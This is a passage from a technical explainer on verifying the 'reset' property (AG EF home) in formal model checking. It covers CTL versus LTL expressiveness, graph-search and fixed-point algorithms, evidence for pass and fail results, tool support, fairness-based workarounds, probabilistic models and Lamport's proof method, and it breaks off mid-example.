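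To see why the test is correct, suppose a CTL formula Φ is equivalent to some LTL formula φ, and let φ′ be what remains of Φ after deleting its path quantifiers. For any trace that ends in a repeating loop of labels, there is a system whose only path has that trace. Only one path starts from each state of this system, so "on all paths" and "on some path" mean the same thing and the quantifiers in Φ make no difference. Lamport had already noticed that the two kinds of logic agree on deterministic systems. Therefore φ′ is true of the trace exactly when Φ is true of the system, which is exactly when φ is true of the trace. Hence φ and φ′ agree on every trace that ends in a loop. Two LTL formulas that disagree on some trace also disagree on one that ends in a loop, so φ and φ′ agree on all traces, and φ′ is also equivalent to Φ.

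AG AF home passes the test, because deleting its quantifiers also leaves GF home, and this time the two formulas are equivalent. If AG AF home is true, the robot gets home again from every point on every path, so every path visits home infinitely often. If it is false, the robot can reach some state from which a path avoids home forever. The route to that state followed by that path visits home only finitely many times, so GF home is false too.

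A formula with only A quantifiers can fail the test and one with an E can pass, so the E in AG EF home does not by itself make translation impossible. Deleting the quantifiers from AF AG p gives F G p, and the three-state system described earlier shows that the two differ. Boker and Shaulian describe a property, found by Bojańczyk in 2008, that both LTL and CTL can express, but that CTL cannot express with A quantifiers alone. The only reliable method is to compare the formula with and without its quantifiers, and Clarke and Draghicescu gave an algorithm for this.

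### The harder question: which LTL formulas are in CTL?

The test has no counterpart for going from LTL to CTL, because an LTL formula has no path quantifiers to delete and there are many ways to add them. Boker and Shaulian wrote in 2018 that nobody knew an algorithm for deciding whether an LTL formula has a CTL equivalent, although people had looked for one since the 1980s.

Maidl made the main advance in 2000 by giving an exact condition for when an LTL formula has an equivalent in the part of CTL that uses only A ("on all paths"). In 2008, Bojańczyk gave an algorithm for checking this condition. He also gave an example of an LTL property that CTL can express only by using E ("on some path"), so the condition doesn't cover all of CTL.

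Boker and Shaulian give partial criteria in terms of deterministic Büchi automata. Such an automaton reads a trace label by label, has at most one possible move at each step, and accepts the trace if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. Every LTL formula with a CTL equivalent has such an automaton. F G p therefore has no CTL equivalent, because it has no such automaton.

Their basic criterion is that a formula has no CTL equivalent if some finite sequence of labels keeps its automaton inside a cycle when read from one state of the cycle, but takes it from another state of the same cycle to a point where it accepts everything that follows. The formula F(p ∧ X p), "p is true twice in a row at some point", meets this condition. Its automaton cycles between "waiting for p" and "just read one p". Reading p in the first state keeps it in the cycle, and reading p in the second leads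 to permanent acceptance. So F(p ∧ X p) has no CTL equivalent, which Emerson and Halpern had proved in 1986 with a long induction over two sequences of models.

Boker and Shaulian also give conditions that guarantee a CTL equivalent, but these leave many formulas undecided. They used their criteria to refute Clarke and Draghicescu's 1988 conjecture about which CTL* formulas are expressible in CTL.

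Although the reset property cannot be written in LTL, the difference between LTL and CTL may not matter much for everyday verification. Boker and Shaulian quote Eisner and Fisman's claim that "the vast majority of properties used in practice" can be written in both logics.

### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem rules out a single LTL formula that is correct for all systems, but a correct formula does exist for any one system. Lamport pointed out that equivalence on one fixed model is trivial, because every statement about that model is either true or false. If the model has the reset property, the LTL formula "true" has the right truth value, and if it doesn't, "false" does. This doesn't help an engineer check the model, because the engineer has to know whether the property holds before choosing the formula.

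The theorem also does not establish how close an LTL formula can come to expressing the reset property. We can determine this too using the single-path systems from the argument for the test.

Suppose first that φ is an LTL formula and every system satisfying it has the reset property. Then φ must imply GF home. Otherwise, some trace ending in a loop would satisfy φ even though the robot is home only finitely often. A system whose only trace is this one would satisfy φ, but the robot would eventually have no way to get home. So GF home is the weakest LTL formula that guarantees the reset property.

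Now suppose that every system with the reset property satisfies φ. Take any trace that ends in a loop and the system that has only this trace. Add a state labelled home, with steps to it from every state, including itself. The enlarged system has the reset property, so φ is true of all its traces, including the original one. Since the reset property places no restriction on individual runs, φ is true of every trace, and every system satisfies it.

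An engineer who replaces AG EF home with an LTL formula, and counts a proof as a pass, therefore has little room to balance false alarms against false passes. If the formula gives no false alarms, every system passes, including model B with its cellar. If it gives no false passes, it is at least as strict as GF home, so model A fails, although the robot there can always get home but may choose to wait.

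## Checking the property directly with CTL

The reset property is true exactly when the system cannot reach a trap state. For a finite model, two graph searches and a comparison are enough to check this.

1. Search forwards from the initial state and collect every state the system can reach.
2. Search backwards from the states labelled home and collect every state from which some path leads home.
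3. Check that the first set lies inside the second. Any state in the first set but not the second is a reachable trap state.

In *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity*, Jančar and Leroux (2022) write this test as Post\*(X) ⊆ Pre\*(H), where X is the set of starting states and H is the set of home states. Post\*(X) is the set of states reachable from X, and Pre\*(H) is the set of states that can reach H.

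The CTL algorithm handles EF with a backward search, which Laroussinie gives as a marking procedure. The procedure first marks every home state and puts it on a list. It then repeatedly takes a state s off the list and looks at each step s′ → s. If s′ is unmarked, the procedure marks it and adds it to the list. When the list is empty, the marked states are the ones where EF home is true.

Each state enters the list at most once, so the search checks each step at most once. The same limits apply to the forward search, and the comparison checks each state once. The total running time therefore grows linearly with the number of states plus the number of steps.

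### A six-state example

Suppose the robot works in a larger building with six places and nine steps.

| State | Steps out |
|---|---|
| dock (labelled home) | hall |
| hall | dock, lift |
| lift | hall, store, ramp |
| store | lift |
| ramp | cellar |
| cellar | cellar |

The forward search from the dock finds the hall, then the lift, then the store and the ramp, and finally the cellar. The robot can reach all six states.

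| Round of the backward search | New state | Because of the step | States so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | (labelled home) | 1 |
| 1 | hall | hall → dock | 2 |
| 2 | lift | lift → hall | 3 |
| 3 | store | store → lift | 4 |
| 4 | none | | 4 |

The search stops after marking four states because the only step into the store comes from the lift, which is already marked. The ramp and the cellar remain unmarked. Both are trap states that the robot can reach, so AG EF home is false.

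An engineer might try to repair the model by letting the robot drive back up the ramp. With the extra step ramp → lift, the backward search finds the ramp in round 3 and reaches five states. But the robot can still drive into the cellar, which leads only to itself, so the property remains false. If she also adds cellar → ramp, the search finds the cellar in round 4 and the property becomes true.

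Adding cellar → lift alone would repair the original model, since the ramp already leads to the cellar. Adding cellar → ramp without ramp → lift would only let the robot drive back and forth between the two trap states.

No step leads from a trap state to a state that can reach home, so a robot that enters a trap state stays among the trap states. In a finite model, it can always go on to a group of trap states that can all reach one another and that no step leaves. In the original model, the only such group is the cellar by itself. Jančar and Leroux call a set that contains at least one state from each of these groups a non-reachability core, and they observe that the reset property fails exactly when the system can reach a state in it. To repair a model by adding steps, an engineer therefore has to add a way out of every such group that the robot can reach. She could also delete lift →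 ramp, which would make the trap states unreachable, but the robot could then no longer use the ramp.

### The same check as fixed points

A CTL model checker usually evaluates a formula from the inside out, without a forward search. For the reset property, this means working through the mu-calculus formula from the previous section:

νX. (μY. home ∨ EX Y) ∧ AX X.

We compute the inner part, EF home, by starting with the empty set as Y and repeatedly replacing Y with home ∨ EX Y until Y stops changing. On the six-state model, this gives sets of size 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, as in the backward search.

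For the outer part, AG, the checker starts with all states and repeatedly removes any state where EF home is false or that has a step out of the current set. The sets shrink as follows.

| Round | States left |
|---|---|
| 0 | dock, hall, lift, store, ramp, cellar |
| 1 | dock, hall, lift, store |
| 2 | dock, hall, store |
| 3 | dock |
| 4 | none |

Round 1 removes the two trap states. Round 2 removes the lift, which has a step to the ramp, and the later rounds remove the states that lead to the lift. AG EF home is therefore false in every state of the original model, including the dock.

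X does not appear in the inner formula, so the checker computes that formula only once. It can also keep the total running time linear by using the equivalent formula ¬EF¬EF home, which avoids re-examining every state in each outer round. The checker searches backwards from home, then searches backwards again from the states the first search did not reach. The property is true if the second search does not reach an initial state.

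### Evidence for a failure and for a success

A single run can show that an LTL formula fails, but it cannot show that the reset property fails, because it does not show what other moves were possible. In the six-state model, the robot can follow the path dock, hall, lift, ramp, cellar, cellar, and so on forever. The fully repaired model has the same path, because the robot can still stay in the cellar, but the reset property is true in that model.

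Evidence for a failure therefore needs two parts:

- a path from an initial state to some state t;
- a set of states that contains t, contains no home state, and has no step leading out of it.

For the original model, the path dock, hall, lift, ramp and the set {ramp, cellar} are enough to show that the property fails. Anyone can check the set by looking at the two steps ramp → cellar and cellar → cellar. If the engineer adds only ramp → lift, the set {ramp, cellar} no longer works, but a path to the cellar and the set {cellar} are enough.

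Tools may supply only the path. The *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (2019), for a model checker from the Italian research institute FBK, says that nuXmv prints a trace that falsifies the property whenever a specification is false, but a trace alone cannot falsify AG EF home. *Non-probabilistic Properties*, a manual page for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, describes a counterexample for "always" and a witness for "can reach", each a single path. An engineer who gets only a path can make its last state the new initial state and check AG ¬home, which should be true if the path ends in a trap.

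A success needs different evidence, because it is a claim about every reachable state. A function d that gives each reachable state a whole number, 0 or more, can certify it. It has to satisfy these conditions:

- d is defined on a set of states that contains the initial state and that no step leaves;
- every state with d = 0 carries the label home;
- every state with d > 0 has a step to a state with a smaller d.

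From any state in the set, the system can keep taking steps that lower d. Since d is a whole number and never goes below 0, these steps eventually reach home. For the fully repaired model, one such function assigns each state the round in which the backward search finds it.

| State | dock | hall | lift | store | ramp | cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

These numbers are also the shortest distances to the dock, so the robot is never more than four steps from it. The original model has no such function, because its cellar leads only to itself and d(cellar) would have to be smaller than d(cellar).

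In nuXmv, the command COMPUTE MIN gives the length of the shortest path from one set of states to another, or infinity if there is none. An engineer can use it to find the distance from a single state to home. FBK warns that the answer may be wrong if the model has deadlock states, which have no outgoing transitions.

### Which tools accept the formula

NuSMV and its successor nuXmv accept the property almost as it stands. The nuXmv grammar allows any CTL formula inside another, and Wijesuriya, in *A Practical Demonstration of the Model Checker NuSMV*, gives AG EF !c as an example of NuSMV's notation, where the exclamation mark means "not". The six-state model looks like this:

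```
MODULE main
VAR loc : {dock, hall, lift, store, ramp, cellar};
ASSIGN
  init(loc) := dock;
  next(loc) := case
    loc = dock  : hall;
    loc = hall  : {dock, lift};
    loc = lift  : {hall, store, ramp};
    loc = store : lift;
    loc = ramp  : cellar;
    TRUE        : cellar;
  esac;
CTLSPEC AG EF (loc = dock)
```

If the model has several initial states, nuXmv counts the formula as true only when it is true in all of them.

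PRISM's *Property Specification* states that PRISM supports "most of" CTL, but doesn't specify there which part is missing. The nested formula should be legal, because PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* allows a property to be any well-typed expression that includes the operators A and E. An engineer can test this by running the formula on model A, where the result should be true, and on model B, where it should be false.

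UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, does not allow nesting in its ordinary queries. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* describes them as a path quantifier and a state quantifier followed by a condition on states, with no nested formulas. In *How to check a simple LTL formula in a TA* (2024), a thread on the UPPAAL forum, a user tried to put "possibly" inside "always" and got a syntax error. Marius Mikučionis replied that UPPAAL doesn't support nested quantifiers and suggested its "leads to" operator instead. But "leads to" requires the second event to happen on every path, so for the robot it would express the recurrence property. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* describes separate queries for games between several players, with their own versions of A and E, so the ban on nesting should not be assumed to apply to them.

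| Tool | Nested AG EF? | What the engineer writes |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV, nuXmv | yes | AG EF home |
| PRISM | yes, according to its grammar | A [ G E [ F "home" ] ] |
| mCRL2, CADP | yes, in the modal mu-calculus | "after any actions, some actions lead to the action home" |
| LTSmin | yes, in its symbolic tools | a CTL or mu-calculus formula |
| UPPAAL | not in symbolic queries | |
| SPIN | no, it takes LTL | |
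| TLC, Alloy | no | |
| SystemVerilog assertions | no, they describe single traces | |

In mCRL2 and CADP, formulas refer to the names of actions, not to labels on states. The engineer therefore needs an action that the system can perform only at home, such as an extra step from the dock to itself. Wayne mentions in Computer Things that there is some discussion of adding possibility properties to TLA+. For now, users of the tools in the lower half of the table need a workaround.

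Fairness constraints can make AG EF home true in a model that contains a trap, just as they can make GF home true in model B despite its cellar. In the definitions that Hassan and colleagues use, A and E range only over fair paths when a model has such constraints. If the engineer has declared that the robot is home infinitely often, no fair path of the six-state model enters the ramp or the cellar, so AG EF home becomes true. She should remove such constraints before checking the reset property.

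A missing step can have the same effect. If the engineer leaves out cellar → cellar, neither the ramp nor the cellar lies on any infinite path, so a checker that considers only infinite paths ignores them. FBK describes this kind of error for one of nuXmv's LTL methods. The command check_fsm looks for deadlock states and is worth running first.

### Models too large to list

Even a linear-time check can be impractical, because the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the design. A circuit with 100 one-bit registers can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to visit one at a time.

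Symbolic model checkers represent a set of states as one formula over the variables of the design. The short formula "register 7 is off", for example, describes half of all the states. Many tools store these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs that share repeated parts of a formula. The NuSMV tutorial presents its CTL checking in this form. The fixed-point computations stay the same, but each round handles a whole set of states at once. This works well when the diagrams stay small, but some designs produce large ones.

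In 2012, Hassan and colleagues developed IICTL, an alternative algorithm that avoids computing the full sets. It relies on IC3, a method that searches for a path from one set of states to another and, if there is none, produces a proof that none exists. The proof is a formula describing a set of states that no step leaves, like the set {ramp, cellar} above. Bradley, who invented IC3, describes it in *Understanding IC3* as one of the best methods of its kind for checking that nothing bad happens.

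For AG EF home, IICTL keeps a growing set of states that it knows can get home, and works roughly as follows.

1. Ask IC3 for a path from an initial state to a state outside the known set. If there is none, the property is true.
2. If there is one, ask IC3 whether home is reachable from the state where the path ends.
3. If it isn't, the property is false, and the path and the proof from IC3 are the evidence.
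4. If it is, add the states on the path home to the known set and go back to step 1.

In the six-state model, the known set starts with the dock. The algorithm finds and adds the hall, then the lift. If IC3 finds the ramp next, the search ends with a failure without checking the store.

Adding one state at a time would be impractical in a model with 10³⁰ states, so IICTL generalises in step 4. It takes the description of a state that can get home, changes the value of one variable, and checks whether every state that fits the new description can get home too. If so, the algorithm drops that variable from the description, which can double the number of states covered. When a state fails this check, the algorithm can also check whether the system can reach that state, since unreachable states don't affect the result.

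Hassan and colleagues tested IICTL on 363 CTL properties of 33 models, with a 300-second limit per check, and compared it with the BDD-based checker VIS.

| Checker | Timeouts | Properties only it solved |
|---|---|---|
| IICTL | 85 | 23 |
| VIS, computing reachable states first | 98 | 15 |
| VIS, without that step | 102 | 1 |

Different methods seem to work well on different models, so if a check runs out of time, it makes sense to try another method. The results do not separate the reset property from other CTL properties, so they show little about how well the methods check it. Hassan and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary because they knew of no collection of branching-time properties from real designs.

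### Petri nets and other infinite models

A Petri net can have infinitely many markings, so neither search is guaranteed to terminate. Best and Esparza's algorithm decides only whether a net has any home state. Jančar and Leroux studied whether a net can always return to a set of markings chosen in advance, which is the version an engineer is more likely to need.

Jančar and Leroux allow the starting markings and the home markings to be any semilinear sets. A linear set consists of a base marking plus any number of copies of certain fixed additions, and a semilinear set is a finite union of linear sets. For example, "three tokens in the first place and an even number in the second" describes a linear set. In 1989, de Frutos Escrig and Johnen found an algorithm for nets with one starting marking and a restricted kind of home set. Jančar and Leroux proved that the general problem is also decidable.

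Their method looks for a non-reachability core with a simple description. For a single home marking b, the argument uses the total number of tokens. A marking is "stuck" if the net cannot reach any marking with fewer total tokens from it. From every marking, the net can reach a stuck one, because the total cannot keep falling forever. If a stuck marking has more tokens than b, the net cannot reach b from it. Only finitely many markings have at most as many tokens as b, and an algorithm can test each one separately. The core consists of the stuck markings from which b is unreachable, and the net fails the home test exactly when it can reach one of them.

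The core also has a finite description. Extra tokens never prevent a Petri net from taking a step, so if the net can lose tokens from some marking, it can also lose them from any larger one. A finite list of smallest markings therefore describes all markings that are not stuck.

The problem is Ackermann-complete, so its worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function, faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. It stays this hard even with one starting marking and one home marking. To prove this, Jančar and Leroux turn any question of the form "can this net reach the marking y?" into a larger net with a chosen home marking. The larger net has one marking from which it cannot reach the home marking, and it can enter this trap only if the original net reaches exactly y.

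No algorithm can decide every case of a slightly more general problem, in which the home set may be everything that a second Petri net can reach. The reset property is also undecidable for models as powerful as general computer programs.

Checking evidence for either answer is much easier than finding it. To show that the property fails, Jančar and Leroux use a path and a set that the net cannot leave, as in the finite case. To show that it holds, they use a set that contains the starting markings and that the net cannot leave, together with a fixed list of action sequences. From every marking in the set, the net must be able to get home by repeating the first sequence some number of times, then the second, and so on. The time needed to check such a certificate is at most a tower of exponentials of fixed height, which grows very fast but far more slowly than the Ackermann function. The certificate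 itself may be extremely large.

### What the check means in a Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent picks actions, and each action leads to next states with fixed probabilities. The graph for the check has a step from s to t whenever some action in s leads to t with probability above 0. The check doesn't otherwise use the probabilities.

In the resulting graph, EF home is true in a state exactly when some choice of actions reaches home from there with positive probability. If the graph has a path home, the agent can pick an action at each state on the path that has a positive probability of leading to the next state. The probability of following the path is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Conversely, if some choice of actions reaches home with positive probability, some finite path home has positive probability, and the graph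 contains that path.

AG extends this to every state the agent might reach, so AG EF home means that from any state the agent can reach with positive probability under some choice of actions, it can choose actions that reach home with positive probability. Suppose that in the original six-state model the robot picks "go to the store" in the lift, and the lift takes it to the ramp by mistake one time in a thousand. The property is then false, even if the robot never chooses the ramp.

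The graph has the step hall → dock even if the robot's attempts to enter the dock from the hall succeed only one time in a million. But in a finite MDP, the reset property still guarantees that some choice of actions gets the agent home with probability 1, although it may take a very long time. Let n be the largest distance home from any reachable state, and let p be the smallest positive transition probability. The agent can always pick an action that has at least probability p of bringing it one step closer to home, so from any reachable state it gets home within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. The probability that it has not got home after k attempts of n steps each is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

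EF home requires only that some choice of actions can lead home, which matters when writing the property in a probabilistic logic. In PCTL, a version of CTL with probabilities that PRISM supports, the formula P>0 [F home] requires a positive probability of getting home under every choice of actions in an MDP. It is therefore false in the hall of model A if the robot can choose to wait there forever. To say that at least one choice gives a positive probability of getting home, the engineer has to negate the claim that every choice gives probability 0, and write ¬P≤0 [F home].

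## Getting the answer from a linear-time tool

An engineer whose tool accepts only linear-time formulas can still find out whether her model has the reset property. She can work out which states can reach home and label them in the model. She can check GF home under a fairness assumption that rules out idling but not entering a trap. Or she can prove the property with a method that Lamport published in 1998. All three use a label or formula that depends on the model, so they don't contradict the theorem that no single LTL formula works for every model.

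### Adding a return label

The return label, canReturn, marks the states from which some path leads to home.

1. Search backwards from the home states, as a CTL checker does for EF home.
2. Add the label canReturn to every state that the search finds.
3. Check the LTL formula G canReturn.

In the six-state building, the backward search finds the dock, the hall, the lift and the store, so the engineer defines canReturn as "the robot is in one of these four places". The check then fails, and the tool returns the path dock, hall, lift, ramp. The evidence for the failure must include both this path and the set of unlabelled states, {ramp, cellar}.

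The method is correct because every reachable state lies on some path. G canReturn is therefore true on all paths exactly when every reachable state has the label, that is, when EF home is true in every reachable state.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the backward search has already found which states have a path home before the engineer uses LTL. The LTL formula is only needed to check the labels along each run. With the new label, models A and B no longer have the same traces, since the hall has the label and the cellar doesn't. The deletion proof doesn't apply either, because removing the step hall → dock from model A takes the label away from the hall, so the remaining path no longer has the trace it had in A.

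If the engineer removes hall → dock but keeps the old label, G canReturn still passes, although the robot can no longer get home. Adding steps is less dangerous because it can only give more states a way home, so an old label can cause a false alarm but not a false pass. New states should start without the label, since a missing label can only cause a false alarm. It is safest to recompute the label after every change to the model.

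Users of TLC, the TLA+ model checker, can compute the label outside the tool. In Computer Things' *What TLA+ Can't Check* (2023), Wayne describes writing the whole state space to disk and loading it into graph software, where a property can be checked with the right graph algorithm. A mailing-list thread, *TLC simulation mode* (2026), describes a modified version of TLC that writes one file of reachable states and another of the steps between them. One user had to turn off temporal property checking to make it work. The size of the model limits this approach. In ahelwer.ca's *The current state of TLA⁺ development* (2025), Helwer puts TLC's speed at about a million states per minute, so a model with a hundred million states would take about 100 minutes.

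Once the engineer has the state graph, she hardly needs LTL for the reset property itself. The file contains only reachable states, so the property is true exactly when the backward search marks all of them. The label is more useful when the ability to return to reset is one part of a larger requirement. Wayne lists several combinations that TLA+ cannot express but that labels of this kind can. In the table, canX marks the states from which x is reachable, canY does the same for y, and alwaysX marks the states from which x is true forever on every path.

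| Requirement | Formula with labels |
|---|---|
| y is possible whenever x is true | G(x → canY) |
| every run reaches a state where x is true and y is possible | F(x ∧ canY) |
| if x is ever possible, it eventually happens | G(canX → F x) |
| some reachable state has x true from then on | G ¬alwaysX, expecting a counterexample |

Labels also make it possible to check that x is reachable from every starting state, which Wayne says has caused him some trouble. An inverted query can't do this, because it finds a counterexample as soon as one starting state leads to x. With the label, the formula is canX, with no temporal operator, since an LTL formula has to be true at the beginning of every run. Reinforcement learning software can use the same labels to assign rewards.

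### Assuming strong fairness for every step

The recurrence property, GF home, gives a false alarm on model A because the robot may wait in the hall forever. Strong fairness for every step removes that run. A path is strongly fair in this sense when, for every step s → t, a path that visits s infinitely often also takes s → t infinitely often. If each state has its own label, LTL can express the condition for one step as

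GF s → GF(s ∧ X t).

The engineer assumes this condition for every step of the model and checks GF home. This gives the right answer for finite systems, because AG EF home is true if and only if GF home is true on every strongly fair path.

Suppose first that AG EF home is true, and take any strongly fair path.

1. Let I be the set of states that the path visits infinitely often. The system has finitely many states, so I is not empty.
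2. If s is in I and s → t is a step, the path takes that step infinitely often, so t is in I too. No step leaves I.
3. Pick any state in I. Some path leads from it to home, and that path cannot leave I, so I contains a home state.
4. The strongly fair path therefore visits home infinitely often.

If AG EF home is false, the system can reach a trap state, from which it can never get home. Some path goes to that state and then, at each state it visits, takes the outgoing step it has used least recently. If this path visits a state infinitely often, it takes each of that state's outgoing steps infinitely often, so the path is strongly fair. But it never gets home after entering the trap, so GF home is false on it.

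In model A, every path visits the hall infinitely often, because the robot either waits there or keeps coming back. A strongly fair path must therefore take the step hall → dock infinitely often, so GF home passes. In model B, a strongly fair path cannot visit the hall infinitely often, because it would have to take the step to the cellar, and no step leads back from there. Every strongly fair path of B therefore ends in the cellar, so GF home fails.

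The assumption that the robot takes hall → dock infinitely often gave a false pass on model B. Strong fairness avoids this because it requires the robot to take that step infinitely often only if it visits the hall infinitely often, which a robot in the cellar never does.

A pass still shows only that the robot can get home. The robot in model A may wait in the hall forever even though the check passes, because strong fairness is assumed only so that a linear-time tool can give the branching-time answer. To conclude that the robot will get home, an engineer has to justify the fairness assumption as a fact about the robot.

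#### Why weak fairness is not enough

Weak fairness requires a step to happen infinitely often only if, from some point on, it is possible at every moment. This is enough for model A, where a waiting robot could go to the dock at any time. It isn't enough for model E, which has these steps:

dock → hall, hall → dock, hall → lift, lift → hall.

The robot can always get home, so the reset property is true. But it can also go back and forth between the hall and the lift forever. The step hall → dock is possible only at every other moment of this run, so weak fairness doesn't require the robot to take it, and GF home fails under weak fairness. Strong fairness excludes the run because the robot keeps coming back to the hall, where the step is possible, and never takes it.

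Weak fairness can cause only false alarms here. It excludes fewer runs than strong fairness does, so if GF home passes with weak fairness, it also passes with strong fairness, and the reset property holds.

Letterio (2025), in *TLC reports that "temporal properties were violated"*, ran into a similar problem with a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. His program stops when some jug holds the right amount. He had declared the program fair, but TLC reported that it might never stop. Wayne pointed out that somebody could keep filling and emptying a jug forever. The declaration gave only weak fairness for the program as a whole, which requires that it keep doing something. Letterio replied that he couldn't think of how to ask his question "without using CTL", and Wayne suggested an inverted query.

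Strong fairness for every step would also have worked. If the puzzle can be solved, it can be solved from every position, because the player can always empty the jugs and start again. Strong fairness for pouring in general might not be enough, since a run could satisfy it by always pouring at the wrong moment. The fairness conditions have to cover each step from each state.

#### What it costs

States with only one outgoing step need no condition. In the six-state building, only the hall and the lift have more than one outgoing step. They have five in total, so five conditions are enough. A realistic model may need millions, and writing them all into an LTL formula is impractical because the running time of LTL model checking can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

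Helwer's 2025 overview lists three model checkers for TLA+ and says that only TLC fully handles liveness properties, such as GF home. Apalache handles some of them, and Spectacle checks only safety properties. For large models, TLC can skip states that differ only by a symmetry, but according to *Config files* on docs.tlapl.us, this doesn't work with liveness properties. These restrictions don't apply to G canReturn because it is a safety property.

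In *Check that both branches are executed*, Lamport (2017) recommended conditions of this kind to a TLA+ user who wanted to check that both branches of his system can happen. The system goes from a start state to either "left" or "right" and then back to the start. Lamport told him to assume strong fairness for each of the two steps out of the start state, and then to check that the start always leads to "left" and always leads to "right".

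Lamport first said that for any formula that is true on some run, there are fairness conditions under which it is true on all runs. He soon corrected this to say that it works only for certain formulas. For example, "the system never goes left" is true on some run, but no fairness conditions on the system's steps can guarantee it, because such conditions always allow a run that begins by going left.

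### The same test with probabilities

A finite Markov chain is a finite transition system in which each step has a fixed positive probability, and the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1. In such a chain, AG EF home is true exactly when GF home has probability 1.

A Markov chain is an MDP with only one action in each state. If AG EF home is true, the earlier argument about MDPs therefore shows that the chain gets home with probability 1 from every reachable state. It returns with probability 1 each time it leaves, so it visits home infinitely often (GF home) with probability 1. If AG EF home is false, the chain reaches some trap state with positive probability and never gets home afterwards, so GF home has probability below 1.

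Suppose each step out of a state is equally likely. In model A, the robot leaves the hall for the dock with probability 1/2 at each step, so GF home has probability 1. In model B, the robot in the hall goes to the dock, stays, or goes to the cellar, each with probability 1/3. When it leaves the hall, it is as likely to go to the cellar as to the dock, so the probability that it gets home k times is (1/2)ᵏ, and GF home has probability 0.

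The test is whether the probability equals 1, because a system that fails the property can still have a probability above 0. For example, if a system chooses once, with equal chances, between a safe loop through home and a trap, the probability is 1/2.

Probabilities over traces can distinguish models A and B even though the two models have exactly the same traces. The set of traces shows only which label sequences are possible, while the probabilities also show how the chance of a return changes during a run. The table gives the probability that the robot is home at the next step, given how many steps in a row it has been away.

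| Steps away so far | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/15 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/42 |

In model B, the longer the robot has been away, the more likely it is to be in the cellar. The traces on which it eventually stops coming home are possible in both models, but their total probability is 0 in A and 1 in B.

The exact probabilities don't affect the test in a finite chain, as long as every step has a positive one. An engineer whose model has no probabilities can therefore make some up and use a probabilistic model checker to test whether GF home has probability 1. The result shows whether the robot always *can* get home, but it doesn't show that the robot *will*, because the made-up probabilities are not part of the model.

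### Why infinite systems are different

Suppose the robot moves along an endless corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the dock is at 0. From the dock it moves to 1, and from every other position it can move one place in either direction. It can always go back to the dock, so the reset property is true.

The run 0, 1, 2, 3, … never returns, but it is strongly fair. The fairness conditions apply only to states that a path visits infinitely often, and the robot visits each position only once. The proof for finite systems fails at its first step because the set I is empty.

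The probability test fails too, because its result depends on how likely the robot is to move each way. If both directions are equally likely, the robot gets home infinitely often with probability 1. If it moves outwards with probability 2/3, its chance of ever getting back from position 1 is 1/2, so it gets home infinitely often with probability 0, even though the reset property is true in both cases.

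These are false alarms. A pass is still reliable in a system with countably many states, because if a trap state is reachable, some strongly fair run never gets home, and the probability of never getting home is positive. But an engineer with an infinite model needs a different method when the property is true and these tests fail.

### Lamport's method

Lamport's method also assumes fairness, but the engineer chooses the assumption to suit the goal. Lamport developed it for TLA, the temporal logic on which TLA+ is based. In TLA, a specification Π is a formula that is true of exactly the runs the system allows. It usually has the form

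Init ∧ G[N] ∧ L,

where Init describes the starting states, N describes the allowed steps, and L is a list of fairness conditions. The square brackets mean that the system may also stand still for a step. (TLA writes □ and ◇ for G and F, and also attaches a list of variables to the brackets.)

#### Closure and machine closure

The closure of Π, written C(Π), is true of a run σ when every finite beginning of σ can continue in some way that satisfies Π:

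C(Π)(σ) = ∀ρ ∃τ : Π(ρ·τ),

where ρ ranges over the finite beginnings of σ, and ρ·τ is ρ followed by the infinite run τ.

For example, take the runs of model A on which the robot gets home infinitely often. The run on which it waits in the hall forever is not one of them, but it belongs to their closure, because after any finite wait the robot could still go home infinitely often. The closure contains every path of A. In model B, the closure of the same condition excludes every path that enters the cellar, because such a path has a finite beginning after which the robot cannot return home.

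A specification is machine closed when its closure is just Init ∧ G[N]. Its fairness conditions then exclude no finite beginning that the steps allow. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* calls this feasibility. Adding GF home gives a machine-closed specification for model A but not for model B. When all the variables are visible, a system has the reset property exactly when adding GF home excludes no finite beginning.

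#### The formula for "always possibly P"

Lamport expresses "always possibly P" for a system Π with the formula

Π(σ) ⇒ ∀ρ ∃τ : Π(ρ·τ) ∧ (F P)(τ),

where ρ again ranges over the finite beginnings of σ. The property holds when this is true of every run σ. However a run begins, it can continue as an allowed run in which P becomes true. The formula mentions Π, so each system has its own.

Lamport's runs record the values of all variables. He says that hiding a variable makes no difference to a possibility property, so the method can ignore hiding. The engineer should therefore apply the formula to the specification with nothing hidden. This matters for the cellar because, if she hides the robot's location and leaves only the label home, models A and B become the same specification, and the formula is true of both.

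#### The proof steps

When the specification is machine-closed and P is a condition on single states, the engineer looks for a helper action M that steers the system towards P.

1. Choose M so that every M step is a step that N allows.
2. Choose fairness conditions K on M, or on parts of it, so that the system keeps making progress.
3. Prove that if the system takes only M steps from some point on, and K holds, then P is true infinitely often: Init ∧ G[N] ∧ FG[M] ∧ K ⇒ GF P.

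This is enough because the system can start following M after any finite beginning of a run, since FG[M] allows the steering to begin at any time. By step 3, P then eventually becomes true. After that, the system can stop following M and continue in any way that satisfies its original fairness conditions. Machine closure guarantees that such a continuation exists. So P is possible after every finite beginning of a run.

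#### Keeping y = 17 possible

In Lamport's example, a system has two whole-number variables, x and y, both 0 at the start. At each step it does one of two things:

- it changes x by 1 in either direction and leaves y alone;
- if x is 0, it leaves x at 0 and changes y by 1 in either direction.

Weak fairness ensures that the system never stops. The goal is to prove that y = 17 always remains possible.

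Checking GF(y = 17) with strong fairness for every step would give a false alarm. The system has infinitely many states, and x can grow forever, as the robot's position can in the corridor. Lamport's helper action steers the system instead:

| Situation | What M does |
|---|---|
| x > 0 | decreases x by 1 |
| x < 0 | increases x by 1 |
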